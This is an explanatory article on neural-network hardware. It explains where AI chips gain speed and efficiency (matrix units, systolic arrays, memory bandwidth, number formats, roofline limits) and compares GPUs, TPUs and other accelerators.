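# Neural-network accelerators, GPUs and CPUs: where the performance gains come from and who controls AI compute

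## Neural-network workloads, and what CPUs, GPUs and accelerators are

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one set of numbers into another using many adjustable values called weights. Such programs recognise speech, translate text and write chatbots' answers. They can run on a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor found in every computer. They can also run on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip originally built for drawing 3D images, or on an accelerator, a chip designed for neural networks from the start. The best-known accelerator is Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which the company has used in its data centres since 2015. "AI chip" is the common name for a data-centre chip that mainly runs neural networks, whether it is a GPU or an accelerator.

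### A layer is a matrix multiplication

A neural network consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as max(0, value), to the result (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*). For example, a layer might have two neurons that both receive the inputs 1, 2 and 3. If the first neuron's weights are 2, −1 and 1, its sum is 2×1 − 1×2 + 1×3 = 3. If the second neuron's weights are 1, 1 and −2, its sum is 1×1 + 1×2 − 2×3 = −3, which max(0, value) turns into 0. Each sum takes three multiplications, and each product is added to a running total. Engineers call one multiplication and the addition that follows it a multiply-accumulate (MAC) and count it as two operations, so this layer needs six MACs, or twelve operations.

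Now let a second set of inputs arrive: 4, 1 and 2. With the weights in one matrix and the inputs in another, both sets go through together:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 2 & 1 \\ 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 9 \\ -3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The work has doubled to twelve MACs, but there are still only six weights to fetch from memory. In general, multiplying an M×K matrix by a K×N matrix takes M×N×K MACs, according to Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*. A layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 neurons, working on 128 sets of inputs, needs about 8.6 billion. The sizes of the matrices fix the schedule in advance, and no step waits on a decision the program has yet to make, so a chip built for the job can leave out most of the circuitry that handles unpredictable steps.

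Large language models use a network design called the transformer, whose layers each contain several such products. The formula in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) works out to 24h² + 4sh operations per token (a word or piece of a word) for one pass through one layer, where h is the width of the layer and s is the number of tokens in the text. If h is 8,192 and s is 4,096, that is about 1.7 billion operations, more than 90% of which are in products with the layer's weights.

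Matrix multiplication accounts for a larger share of a neural network's arithmetic than of its running time. In *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020), Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues profiled the training of one layer of BERT, an early transformer, on an Nvidia V100 GPU. Matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the operations but only 61% of the time. Much of the remaining time went to steps that do little arithmetic and mostly move data. Even if matrix multiplication had taken no time, the layer would have run only about 2.6 times faster. For a newer model with 8 billion weights, *Compression Trinity* (2026) attributes 51.8% of training time to the layers that multiply by weights and another 9.6% to attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another.

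### Training and inference, prefill and decode

Training sets a network's weights, and inference runs the finished network. In a training step, the network processes some examples, and the software then works backwards through the layers to find how each weight should change. Each step therefore requires three matrix multiplications per weight matrix, one forward and two backward. A training run can last for weeks, while chatbot users expect a reply within seconds.

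Training and inference have also differed in number format, meaning how many bits represent each value and how the format divides them. *AI Acceleration*, a textbook chapter, gives 16 or 32 bits as typical for training and 8 as often enough for inference. But *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that 8-bit floating-point formats are now standard on recent chips for both. Narrower formats save memory and allow smaller circuits, so comparing two chips at different formats can mislead.

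Inference with a language model has two phases, prefill and decode. Prefill processes all the tokens of the prompt at once, much as training does (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). Decode then produces the answer one token at a time, with each step depending on the one before. The key-value cache, a store of intermediate results, links the two phases and grows with the length of the text.

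In terms of the small example, prefill has many columns of inputs, while decode for a single user has one. During that decode, the chip uses each weight it reads from memory for only one MAC, and its arithmetic units sit idle until the next weight arrives. Arithmetic speed therefore usually limits prefill, while memory bandwidth usually limits decode. Operators can serve many users in one batch to reuse each weight, but the chip must still read a separate cache for every user. In the modelling in *SPAD* (2025), however, very short and very long prompts pushed prefill towards the memory limit, and large batches pushed decode towards the arithmetic limit.

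### How each chip divides its silicon

A CPU has to run any program, including one that jumps to a different part of its code every few instructions. Stanford CS149's lecture slides *Hardware Specialization* (2025) list the steps in executing an instruction. The processor reads and decodes it, checks whether it depends on unfinished work, finds a free unit, moves the data there, does the arithmetic and moves the result back. Only the arithmetic is the calculation the programmer wanted. CPUs therefore use much of their area for control circuits and caches, which are small, fast memories that keep recently used data close by.

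Nvidia's *Introduction* to programming its GPUs explains that a CPU runs a few tens of instruction sequences at once, each as fast as possible, whereas a GPU runs thousands, each more slowly, and devotes more of its transistors to arithmetic. Neighbouring arithmetic units in a GPU perform the same operation on different data, so they can share control circuitry. In Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, each group of 16 basic arithmetic units shares one set of control circuitry.

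On the first TPU's floor plan, data buffers take 37% of the chip, arithmetic 30%, input and output 10%, and control 2%. Jouppi and colleagues say control takes a much larger share on a CPU or GPU. The chip had 65,536 MAC units and no caches, and it received its instructions from a CPU in the same server instead of fetching them itself. Later TPUs also have little control hardware relative to arithmetic. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online book *How To Scale Your Model* by Google authors, describes a single control core in charge of 2,048 arithmetic units and four matrix units. According to the chapter, this design makes the chip efficient but also restricts it, because it is poorly suited to programs whose sequence of steps depends on the data.

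### Memory, manufacture and the companies involved

AI chips use two main kinds of memory. SRAM sits on the processor itself, next to the arithmetic units; it is very fast, but it takes up costly area. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips, the ordinary kind of computer memory, in the same package as the processor. It holds far more and delivers it more slowly. Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The xPU-athalon*, set out the specifications of eight platforms, five of which show the trade:

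| Chip | Memory that holds the weights | Capacity | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (GPU) | HBM | 80 GB | 3.35 |
| AMD MI300 (GPU) | HBM | 192 GB | 5.3 |
| Google TPU v5e | HBM | 16 GB | 0.82 |
| Groq | SRAM | 0.23 GB | 80 |
| Cerebras CS-3 (one chip the size of a silicon wafer) | SRAM | 44 GB | 21,000 |

Because of these capacities, a language model with 70 billion weights needs between 2 and 576 accelerators, depending on the platform. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, judge that SRAM alone is not enough for large language models, and note that Groq and Cerebras both later had to add external DRAM. Google's TPU 8i combines both types of memory, with 384 MB of SRAM and 288 GB of HBM, according to Vahdat in the company's announcement, *Our eighth generation TPUs*.

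A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Nodes are named by a length in nanometres, though the number no longer measures any particular part of the chip. Newer nodes fit more transistors into the same area and usually need less energy per operation, whatever the chip's design. A newer accelerator can therefore outperform an older GPU without having a better design. Amazon's Trainium3 accelerator, which began shipping in December 2025, is a 3 nm chip, while the H100 GPU is made on a 4 nm process. The first TPU did not have this advantage, since it was a 28 nm chip and the Intel CPU that Google compared it with was made on a newer 22 nm process.

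Several companies usually share the work of making an AI chip. Nvidia designs its GPUs and leaves manufacture to foundries, which the Henry Fund (2025), an investment fund at the University of Iowa, calls a fabless arrangement. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes the H100. Memory makers supply the HBM, and in 2026 Nvidia announced a multiyear technology partnership with one of them, the Korean company SK hynix. A packager then joins the processor and memory into one component. These roles can overlap. Intel, for example, made the CPU in Google's comparison in its own factories.

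A company that designs its own accelerator replaces Nvidia only as the designer. It still needs a foundry, a packager and, in most cases, HBM. This memory is scarce, and Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that the shortage that began in 2025 will last at least until the end of 2027.

### Why the categories overlap

In 2017 Nvidia began building matrix units, which it calls tensor cores, into its GPUs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes each as multiplying two 4×4 matrices in a single clock cycle, which is 64 MACs by the rule above. According to the Stanford figures, the H100's tensor cores reach 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format, against 134 trillion for its general-purpose units. Google's *How To Scale Your Model* defines a TPU as a core that specialises in matrix multiplication, attached to HBM. Its chapter *How to Think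 About GPUs* defines a modern GPU as a set of such cores, also connected to HBM.

Functions have moved from separate chips into the CPU before. Intel introduced the 8087, a separate chip for floating-point arithmetic, in 1980, and by 1989 had built the same function into its main processor.

Accelerators remain programmable. Of Google's two main TPUs of 2026, the 8t is stronger in training and the 8i in inference, but Vahdat writes that both can run various workloads and accept programs in PyTorch and JAX, frameworks that developers already use. Other makers offer less software support. Golden and colleagues found that Groq's software supported a few hundred of PyTorch's more than 3,000 operations, and that getting one Llama model to run on nine Groq racks took about a year and a half. The Energy Mag reported that Nvidia has licensed Groq's technology, so the companies no longer divide clearly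 into GPU makers and accelerator makers.

GPUs still differ from accelerators mainly in their wider range of uses. Nvidia lists scientific computing, data analytics and 3D graphics, as well as AI, among the uses of its chips. A claim that accelerators beat GPUs means little without the GPU, the workload and the year. Google's 2017 comparison used the Nvidia K80, which had no tensor cores, so its result can't be assumed to apply to an H100.

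### Four meanings of "faster"

Chip makers' specifications usually lead with peak operations per second, the most arithmetic a chip could do if data always arrived on time. Ma and Patterson warn that a high peak does not necessarily mean high performance during decode, because memory limits speed.

Users notice how long they wait for the first or last token of an answer. Large batches raise a chip's total output but can make each person wait longer. When Google required one of its applications to answer within 7 milliseconds in 99% of cases, the K80 could deliver 37% of its maximum output and the TPU 80% of its own.

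Where electricity is the limit, work per joule matters. This is the same measure as "performance per watt", since a watt is one joule per second. This efficiency depends on how busy the machine is. Golden and colleagues found that the Cerebras CS-3 took 23% as long as an H100 to produce each token with a small model. But the CS-3 draws 80% of its rated power when idle, so it has to be busy about a third of the time to match the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s.

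Work per dollar is the hardest of the four to check because large buyers negotiate their prices in private. Jouppi and colleagues could not publish what Google paid, so they used performance per watt instead. In *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) estimated costs using a model from their firm, SemiAnalysis. In one test with many simultaneous requests, Google's Ironwood TPU produced 5% more tokens per second than Nvidia's B200 GPU and, on those estimates, 50% more per dollar. But users waited 5.4 seconds for the first token on Ironwood, compared with 3.8 seconds on the B200.

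The first question is how much of the performance gains comes from specialised design, and how much from newer process nodes, faster memory, narrower number formats and better software. The second is whether the gains shift control over AI compute from companies that sell GPUs to those that can design their own chips, or away from governments that wrote their rules with GPUs in mind.

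## Energy accounting: where a chip's power goes and what specialisation removes

Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts. A chip already at its power limit can do more arithmetic per second only if each operation takes less energy. Designers therefore measure the energy of each operation in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. These measurements explain why matrix hardware beats a CPU by so much, and suggest that it can save much less energy compared with a GPU that has tensor cores.

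### The price of arithmetic and the price of data

Most such accounts start from the figures for a 45 nm process in *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)* (Horowitz, 2014). *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) lists them beside the silicon area of each circuit. The last row of the table comes from IIT Guwahati lecture slides, which cite the same talk.

| Operation (45 nm) | Energy (pJ) | Area (square micrometres) |
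|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer add | 0.03 | 36 |
| 32-bit integer add | 0.1 | 137 |
| 8-bit integer multiply | 0.2 | 282 |
| 32-bit integer multiply | 3.1 | 3,495 |
| 16-bit floating-point add | 0.4 | 1,360 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiply | 1.1 | 1,640 |
| 32-bit floating-point multiply | 3.7 | 7,700 |
| Read 32 bits from a small (8 KB) SRAM | 5 | |
| Read 32 bits from DRAM | 640 | |
| Complete add instruction on a CPU | 70 | |

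Reading one number from DRAM takes as much energy as 6,400 additions, and reading one from the small SRAM next to the arithmetic units takes as much as 50. A complete add instruction uses 70 pJ. Fetching the instruction from its cache takes 25 pJ, the register file, which holds the numbers the processor is working on, takes 6 pJ, and control takes nearly all the rest. A chip with a dedicated adder does the same job with less than 1 pJ.

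Some versions of the table have a much higher DRAM figure. *Hurdles on the road to AGI*, a January 2026 Stanford slide deck by the computer architect John Hennessy, lists 1,300 to 2,600 pJ. Its figure for the smallest cache is also double the one above, so its figures are probably for a 64-bit read rather than a 32-bit one.

Nobody makes leading AI chips at 45 nm any more, and every figure in the table has fallen since. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates about 0.15 pJ for a 16-bit floating-point operation and about 5 pJ for each bit read from DRAM. Reading a 16-bit number from DRAM therefore takes about 80 pJ, roughly 530 times as much energy as the operation. In the 2014 figures, the same read takes about 290 times as much energy as a 16-bit multiplication. The two sources may define an operation slightly differently, but newer manufacturing clearly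 hasn't closed the gap.

### What one instruction costs

Dally, Balfour and colleagues (2008), in *Efficient Embedded Computing*, traced where the energy goes in a small processor of the kind used in phones and cameras. An arithmetic operation took 10 pJ on average. Supplying its instruction took another 70 pJ, and supplying its data took 47 pJ. The processor also fetched 1.7 instructions for every useful one, because programs have to update loop counters and work out memory addresses. Each useful 10 pJ operation therefore took about 216 pJ in total, excluding the clock and control logic, which used 24% of the processor's energy.

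Large CPUs are less efficient because they also predict which way a program will branch and reorder its instructions as it runs. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (Dally, Turakhia and Han, 2020) reports that an integer add instruction on a 28 nm ARM processor takes more than 250 pJ, about 4,000 times the 0.063 pJ used by the addition itself.

Integer addition is close to the worst case because it uses about the least energy of any processor operation. The same overhead is far smaller relative to the energy of a floating-point multiplication. A programmable chip can also avoid most of the overhead. The 2008 team designed a processor called ELM that still ran ordinary programs but kept its current loop in a tiny instruction store, which used 0.1 pJ per bit read instead of 3.4 pJ. It also placed four-entry registers directly beside the arithmetic units, which cut the energy needed to read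 a number from 17 pJ to 1.3 pJ. ELM used 23 times less energy than the conventional embedded processor, and only 1.5 to 3 times as much as fixed circuits for the same tasks. GPU designers have since achieved much of the same saving.

### One instruction for many operations

The simplest way to reduce this overhead is to make each instruction do more. Suppose that handling an instruction takes 30 pJ and a 16-bit multiply-accumulate (MAC) takes 1.5 pJ. Overhead is 95% of the energy if each instruction performs one MAC, but less than a quarter if it performs 64, because the arithmetic then takes 96 pJ.

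CPUs have long had instructions that apply one operation to several numbers at once. These save energy by fetching and decoding one instruction for several operations, but each operation still needs its data. Stanford's CS149 slides show that in video encoding, even with these instructions, the arithmetic units use only a small fraction of the energy. In matrix multiplication, a chip can fetch less data per operation because each weight is used with many inputs and each input with many weights.

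### A systolic array, cycle by cycle

A systolic array is a grid of multiply-accumulate units in which each unit passes data directly to its neighbours. The idea dates from the 1970s, and Google revived it for the TPU.

For example, a layer might have two inputs and two neurons, with weights 2 and 3 for neuron 1 and weights 1 and 4 for neuron 2. It receives two sets of inputs, A = (4, 1) and B = (2, 5). The chip first loads the weights into a 2×2 grid, with neuron 1's weights in the left column and neuron 2's in the right, where they stay throughout. Inputs enter from the left and move one cell to the right every clock cycle, while partial sums move one cell down. The second number of each set enters the bottom row one cycle after the first enters the top row, so that it arrives at the same time as the matching partial sum.

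| Cycle | Top left (weight 2) | Top right (weight 1) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4×2 = 8 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 2×2 = 4 | 4×1 = 4 | 8 + 1×3 = **11** | idle |
| 3 | idle | 2×1 = 2 | 4 + 5×3 = **19** | 4 + 1×4 = **8** |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 2 + 5×4 = **22** |

The bold numbers leave the bottom of the grid as finished results: 11 and 19 from neuron 1, and 8 and 22 from neuron 2. The grid has done eight MACs. A processor that fetched a weight and an input for each MAC would have made 16 reads. The grid made eight, four for the weights and four for the inputs, and wrote no partial sums back to memory.

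The saving grows with the size of the grid. The first TPU's array was 256 cells on each side, so with 256 sets of inputs it performs 256³ MACs, or about 16.8 million. Fetching both numbers for every MAC would take 33.6 million reads, whereas the array needs 131,072, which is 256 times fewer. Dally puts a 32-bit read from a megabyte-sized SRAM at 50 pJ, so reading one byte uses roughly 12.5 pJ. Two such reads per MAC would use 25 pJ, against about 0.3 pJ for the 8-bit arithmetic. Reusing each number 256 times cuts the energy for reads to about 0.1 pJ per MAC.

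Google's own claim is more cautious. In the talk *Architectures for the AI Era*, Jouppi (2025), one of the TPU's designers, claims more than 100-fold reuse of fetched data and a more than tenfold cut in energy overhead per operation.

The drawback is that cells sit idle, as the table shows. An array of 256×256 cells needs 510 extra cycles to fill and drain, however many sets of inputs it processes. With 256 sets, the multiplication takes 766 cycles and the average cell works for a third of them. With 4,096 sets, cells are busy 89% of the time. With a single set, as when a language model writes for one user, each cell works for one cycle out of 511. A chip can reduce the idle time by starting the next multiplication before the last one has drained, but the idle time remains significant when the matrices are small relative to the array, as *A Cross-Domain Matrix Engine for Signal Processing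 and Deep Neural Net Inference* (2026) points out.

### Short wires, and no need for surprises

Moving a number across a chip takes energy even when no memory is involved. Dally (2023) estimates in *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* that carrying one bit one millimetre takes 0.1 pJ. At that rate, an addition uses as much energy as moving its operands 10 micrometres. A 48 mm round trip on a large GPU takes 4.8 pJ per bit, or about 150 pJ for a 32-bit number. In a systolic array, most trips are only one cell long.

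The regular order of the work also makes some hardware unnecessary. Graphics programs read memory in patterns that a chip can't predict, so a GPU keeps many threads in progress and switches to another whenever one has to wait. It has to hold each waiting thread's data in a register file. Thottethodi and Vijaykumar, writing on the blog of SIGARCH, a computer-architecture society, put the size of this file at 256 KB for each multiprocessor, one of the units into which Nvidia divides its GPUs. A neural network reads its weights in sequence, so a specialised chip can fetch the next block of weights while it works on the current one. Thottethodi and Vijaykumar estimate that a buffer of 1 or 2 KB is enough for this.

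Control takes up only 2% of the second TPU's area, as it does on the first, compared with 30% of a CPU core from Intel's Skylake generation, according to Hennessy's Stanford slides. But memory takes up 44% of the second TPU, more than the 33% that caches take up on the CPU core. Google's designers moved the decision about which data to keep nearby from circuitry to software, but the chip still needs memory to hold that data.

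### Number formats and their cost in accuracy

Using narrower numbers saves energy on both data movement and arithmetic. Halving the number of bits halves the data to move, and the energy needed for a multiplication falls roughly with the square of the bit width. In Horowitz's figures, a 32-bit integer multiplication takes about 16 times as much energy as an 8-bit one.

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, the exponent bits set how large or small the number can be, and the fraction bits set how closely spaced the possible values are.

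| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 |
| FP8 (two common versions) | 4 or 5 | 3 or 2 |
| FP4 (common version) | 2 | 1 |

BF16 started as a way to save storage. According to Jouppi, Google's software truncated each FP32 number to its top 16 bits. This preserved FP32's full range, whereas FP16 cannot represent finite values above 65,504. When Google designed its second TPU, the team realised that the chip could multiply BF16 numbers, add the products in FP32 and get the same results as the existing software. The multipliers could also be smaller. Counting the leading 1 that neither format stores, BF16 multiplies 8-bit fractions and FP16 multiplies 11-bit ones. Because a multiplier's circuitry grows with roughly the square of the fraction's width, a BF16 multiplier needs only about half as much as an FP16 one.

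Four bits can distinguish only 16 values. If a whole matrix shares one scale, a single large weight stretches the range and most of the others round to zero. Giving each small group of numbers its own scale reduces this error. Dally reports measurements from an Nvidia test chip. BERT-Base, a 2018 language model, scored 87.5% on a reading-comprehension test in FP32. Plain 4-bit integers lowered the score by 80 percentage points. With a separate scale for every 64 numbers, the loss was 0.7 points, the same as with 8-bit integers, and the chip did about 2.3 times as many inferences per joule as at 8 bits. DeiT-Small, a small image classifier, lost 3.6 points at 4 bits with scaling and 0.7 at 8 bits.

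These results show that the way a chip scales its 4-bit numbers can determine whether a model works at all. They don't show how much loss to expect from a current model, because they are for integers, not FP8 or FP4, and BERT-Base has about 110 million weights, hundreds of times fewer than a large chatbot model. An average can also hide rare failures, and Jouppi warns that for large language models "one mistake in a billion can make the news".

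None of this separates accelerators from GPUs any longer. Nvidia's H100 runs BF16 at the same speed as FP16, and *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) lists the B200 at 10 quadrillion operations per second in FP8 and 20 quadrillion in FP4.

### How tensor cores apply the same method

GPUs have also adopted large instructions. Modal's *What is a Tensor Core?* describes one called HMMA.16816, whose number gives the three matrix dimensions, 16, 8 and 16. Each instruction performs 16 × 8 × 16 = 2,048 MACs. The GPU issues it once for a group of 32 threads, which works out to 64 MACs per thread.

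The tensor cores that execute the instruction have grown quickly. Kim, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Virgo*, estimate from published speeds that each tensor core had 64 MAC units in the V100 of 2017, 256 in the A100 and 512 in the H100. Each H100 multiprocessor has four tensor cores and therefore 2,048 MAC units, whereas the SIGARCH post assumed about 128. The post's case against GPUs thus applies to a design without tensor cores and is now much weaker.

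The internal workings of a tensor core are less certain. *A Cross-Domain Matrix Engine for Signal Processing and Deep Neural Net Inference* describes tensor cores as forming many products at once and summing them in a network of adders, without passing data step by step through a grid. This design needs as many multipliers and adders as a systolic array of the same capacity and avoids most of the filling and draining, but it processes smaller blocks of work. Modal notes that the internals are unknown and that researchers who have tried to infer them from timing disagree.

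Smaller blocks reuse each input less. One HMMA instruction performs 2,048 MACs on 384 input values, about an eleventh of the 4,096 needed if each MAC fetched its inputs separately. The 256×256 array in the example reduced fetches 256-fold. A GPU makes up some of the difference by holding larger blocks in its registers and shared memory, but it has to read them again for each new instruction.

### What an accelerator can still save over a modern GPU

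Dally has published estimates of the overhead that remains. He puts fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its operands at 30 pJ, and compares that with the energy of the arithmetic at 45 nm. His slide gives overheads of 2000%, 500%, 22% and 16%, but the first two figures are ratios to the arithmetic while the last two work out as shares of the total. Put on one basis, they look like this:

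| Instruction | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | Overhead as share of total | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFMA (one 16-bit MAC) | 1.5 | 30 | 95% | 21-fold |
| HDP4A (short dot product) | 6 | 30 | 83% | 6-fold |
| HMMA (16-bit tensor core) | 110 | 30 | 21% | 1.27-fold |
| IMMA (8-bit tensor core) | 160 | 30 | 16% | 1.19-fold |

The HMMA figure is consistent with an operation of about 64 MACs, which was the size of a first-generation tensor core and is also one thread's share of the larger instruction. An accelerator that did the same arithmetic with no instruction overhead would save about a fifth of the energy. Compared with a GPU without tensor cores, it could have saved 95%.

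Dally is Nvidia's chief scientist, and the estimate supports his company's case that accelerators need not replace GPUs. The 30 pJ also excludes the energy used by the separate instructions that calculate addresses and by writing results back to registers.

Kim and colleagues at Berkeley built GPU designs from open-source components, with matrix units in the style of the A100 and the H100. They then built a version called Virgo, in which one systolic array serves a whole group of GPU cores and largely bypasses their registers. On matrix multiplication, Virgo used 32.5% less energy than the H100-style design and 80.3% less than the A100-style one. It executed 8% as many instructions as the H100-style design. The matrix units used about the same energy in all the designs, so nearly all the saving came from the hardware around them.

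A 32.5% cut is a factor of about 1.5. The team modelled 16 nm designs in software rather than measuring Nvidia's chips, and it subtracted idle power because its GPU core wasted so much of it. Nvidia's engineers may have trimmed overheads that the open-source core still has, in which case 1.5 is too high. Virgo also keeps its GPU cores, so an accelerator without them might save more.

The H100's specifications give a rough ceiling on further gains in energy efficiency. The chip is rated at about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 700 watts, or 0.7 pJ per operation, including memory and everything else. If the operation itself takes 0.15 pJ, as estimated in 2023, a chip that used no energy to move data would be at most about 4.7 times as efficient. The 0.15 pJ estimate isn't specific to the H100's process, and the chip may not reach its rated speed and rated power together, so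 only the ceiling's order of magnitude is reliable. It is still far below the factor of 4,000 for an addition on a CPU.

A comparison of real chips by Dally and colleagues fits this picture. Nvidia's T4, a GPU with tensor cores, and Goya, an accelerator from the start-up Habana, had nearly identical arithmetic per watt, but Goya classified about 150 images per second for each watt and the T4 about 71. Dally's team attributes the difference to Goya's low-power memory, which a GPU maker can also buy. The T4 used a faster graphics type. So when an accelerator's advantage over a GPU of the same generation is well beyond 1.5 times, it makes sense to check for differences in memory, process node, number format and how busy each chip was before crediting the matrix unit.

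### Energy per operation is not energy per answer

Suppose a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights is generating text for one user. For each token, the chip reads every weight from DRAM once, which takes 5.6 joules at 5 pJ per bit. The arithmetic takes about 0.02 joules at 0.15 pJ per operation, so even a matrix unit that used no energy would save less than 1% of the total. With 256 users in a batch, reading the weights takes only about 0.02 joules per user, so the efficiency of the arithmetic matters again. Each user's key-value cache must also be read, however, which adds to the memory energy. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) makes the general point that accelerators can improve efficiency 10 to 1,000 times, but only for applications that leave DRAM and the caches mostly idle.

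Nvidia's DGX H100 server has a rated power of 11.3 kilowatts, of which its eight GPUs account for 5.6, according to Dally's figures. Other processors, network equipment, cooling and power conversion use much of the rest. An accelerator that halved the GPUs' energy use and changed nothing else would therefore cut the server's by about a quarter.

The energy used per answer also depends on how much computation the chosen model needs. In a comparison in Hennessy's Stanford slides, a model with 14 billion weights reached 98% of the accuracy of one with 32 billion, using 20% of the energy. That fivefold saving is larger than any that a better matrix unit could still provide, based on the accounts above.

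## Performance models: the limits set by memory, communication and power

An AI chip has to wait for data to arrive before it can compute, however little energy it uses per operation. A simple model called the roofline estimates how much of a chip's arithmetic capacity a program can use, based on the chip's peak speed, its memory bandwidth and the program's arithmetic intensity. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations the program performs for each byte it moves from memory.

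### The roofline model

$$\text{attainable speed}=\min(\text{peak speed},\ \text{bandwidth}\times\text{arithmetic intensity})$$

On a graph of speed against intensity (operations per byte), this gives a line that slopes upward and then becomes flat at the peak speed. Golden and colleagues list the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and its memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second. A program that performs 100 operations per byte can therefore reach at most 335 trillion operations per second, or 17% of the peak. The line becomes flat at 1,979 ÷ 3.35 = 591 operations per byte. A program below that point is memory-bound, and one above it is compute-bound.

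The formula assumes that the chip reads its next data while it works on the current data. If it did one after the other, the total time would be the sum of the two times, which is never more than twice the longer one. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of How To Scale Your Model, shows that the formula can therefore underestimate the total time by at most a factor of two. Chips also tend to run below their claimed peak speeds. The chapter, which was written at Google, says that the H100 and B200 usually achieve 80 to 85% of the claimed peak, and TPUs closer to 95%.

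### The arithmetic intensity of decode

Suppose a layer has D inputs and F neurons, and the chip runs B tokens through it together. That takes 2BDF operations. With 8-bit numbers, the chip reads DF bytes of weights and BD bytes of inputs, and writes BF bytes of results:

$$\text{intensity}=\frac{2BDF}{DF+BD+BF}\approx 2B\quad\text{when } B \text{ is much smaller than } D \text{ and } F$$

For a layer with 8,192 inputs, 8,192 neurons and a batch of 128, the exact intensity is 248 and the approximation gives 256. With 16-bit numbers, every byte count doubles, so the exact intensity halves to 124, the figure in NVIDIA's guide.

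During decode, each user adds one token per step, so B is the number of users in the batch. The intensity is 2 for one user, and the H100 needs 591 to keep its arithmetic units busy. The chip therefore becomes compute-bound when 2B reaches 591, at about 295 users.

The same calculation works for newer chips. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second and about 7.37 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for the TPU generation of late 2025. Nvidia rates eight B200s, from its contemporary Blackwell generation, at 72 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, or 9 quadrillion per GPU. That rating assumes that two of every four weights are zero and the chip can skip them. Dense multiplication runs at half that speed, or 4.5 quadrillion per GPU. Dally's figure of 10 quadrillion for the B200 is close to the sparse rating. The last row shows Nvidia's next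 generation, Rubin, for which the company's figures are still preliminary.

The table applies these numbers to a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights. The last column leaves out the arithmetic in attention.

| Chip | Peak, dense 8-bit (trillion per second) | Bandwidth (TB per second) | Batch at which decode becomes compute-bound | Time to read 70 GB of weights | Arithmetic for a prompt of 8,192 tokens |
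|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 295 | 20.9 ms | 580 ms |
| Ironwood | 4,614 | 7.37 | 313 | 9.5 ms | 249 ms |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 281 | 8.8 ms | 255 ms |
| Rubin | 17,500 | 22 | 398 | 3.2 ms | 66 ms |

For a single user, the H100 has to read all 70 GB for every token, so it can't produce more than about 48 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.07 milliseconds, and the chip's arithmetic units sit idle for the remaining 20.8. If 295 users share the batch, the reading still takes 21 milliseconds, so in this simple model the chip produces 295 times as many tokens without slowing the output for any user.

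### Why a better matrix unit leaves this limit in place

Below the break-even batch size, peak arithmetic speed has no effect on the time per token. An accelerator with the H100's memory and an infinitely fast matrix unit would still take 21 milliseconds per token. Doubling the H100's arithmetic speed would only raise its break-even batch size from 295 users to 591.

Nvidia made this kind of change between the B200 and the B300. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*, 4-bit arithmetic became 1.5 times as fast, while memory bandwidth stayed at 8 terabytes per second. With 4-bit numbers the intensity is 4B, so the break-even batch size rose from 281 to 422. The faster arithmetic speeds up the processing of long prompts but not decoding in small batches.

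Ironwood and the B200 depend on the same kind of memory, and the B200, a GPU, reads the weights about 8% faster. Specialisation can help in another way, because a designer who expects mostly decode can give a chip less arithmetic and more bandwidth. Google did this in 2026 with the TPU 8i, its inference chip. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, a news site, the 8i has 20% less 4-bit arithmetic and 32% more bandwidth than the 8t, the training chip. It becomes compute-bound at 294 users, against 483 for the 8t. ServeTheHome (2026) reported that Google said at the Hot Chips conference that it made this choice because inference needs more HBM and SRAM per unit of compute. But the B200 becomes compute-bound at even fewer users, so this balance isn't unique to accelerators.

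Memory bandwidth, which US export rules also use as a measure, has been harder to increase than arithmetic speed. Ma and Patterson report that from 2012 to 2022 the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. The gap would be wider for the lower-precision formats that neural networks use, because tensor cores, which speed up arithmetic in those formats, arrived in that decade. The price of HBM, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, also rose 1.35-fold from 2023 to 2025, while ordinary DDR4 memory became cheaper by both measures.

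Storing weights in fewer bits reduces the time needed to read them. At 4 bits, the model takes up 35 GB, and the H100 reads it in 10.4 milliseconds. A chip can also store weights in 8 bits and calculate in 16. On Google's TPU v5e, this lowers the break-even batch size from 240 to 120, because the chip reads half as many bytes for the same arithmetic.

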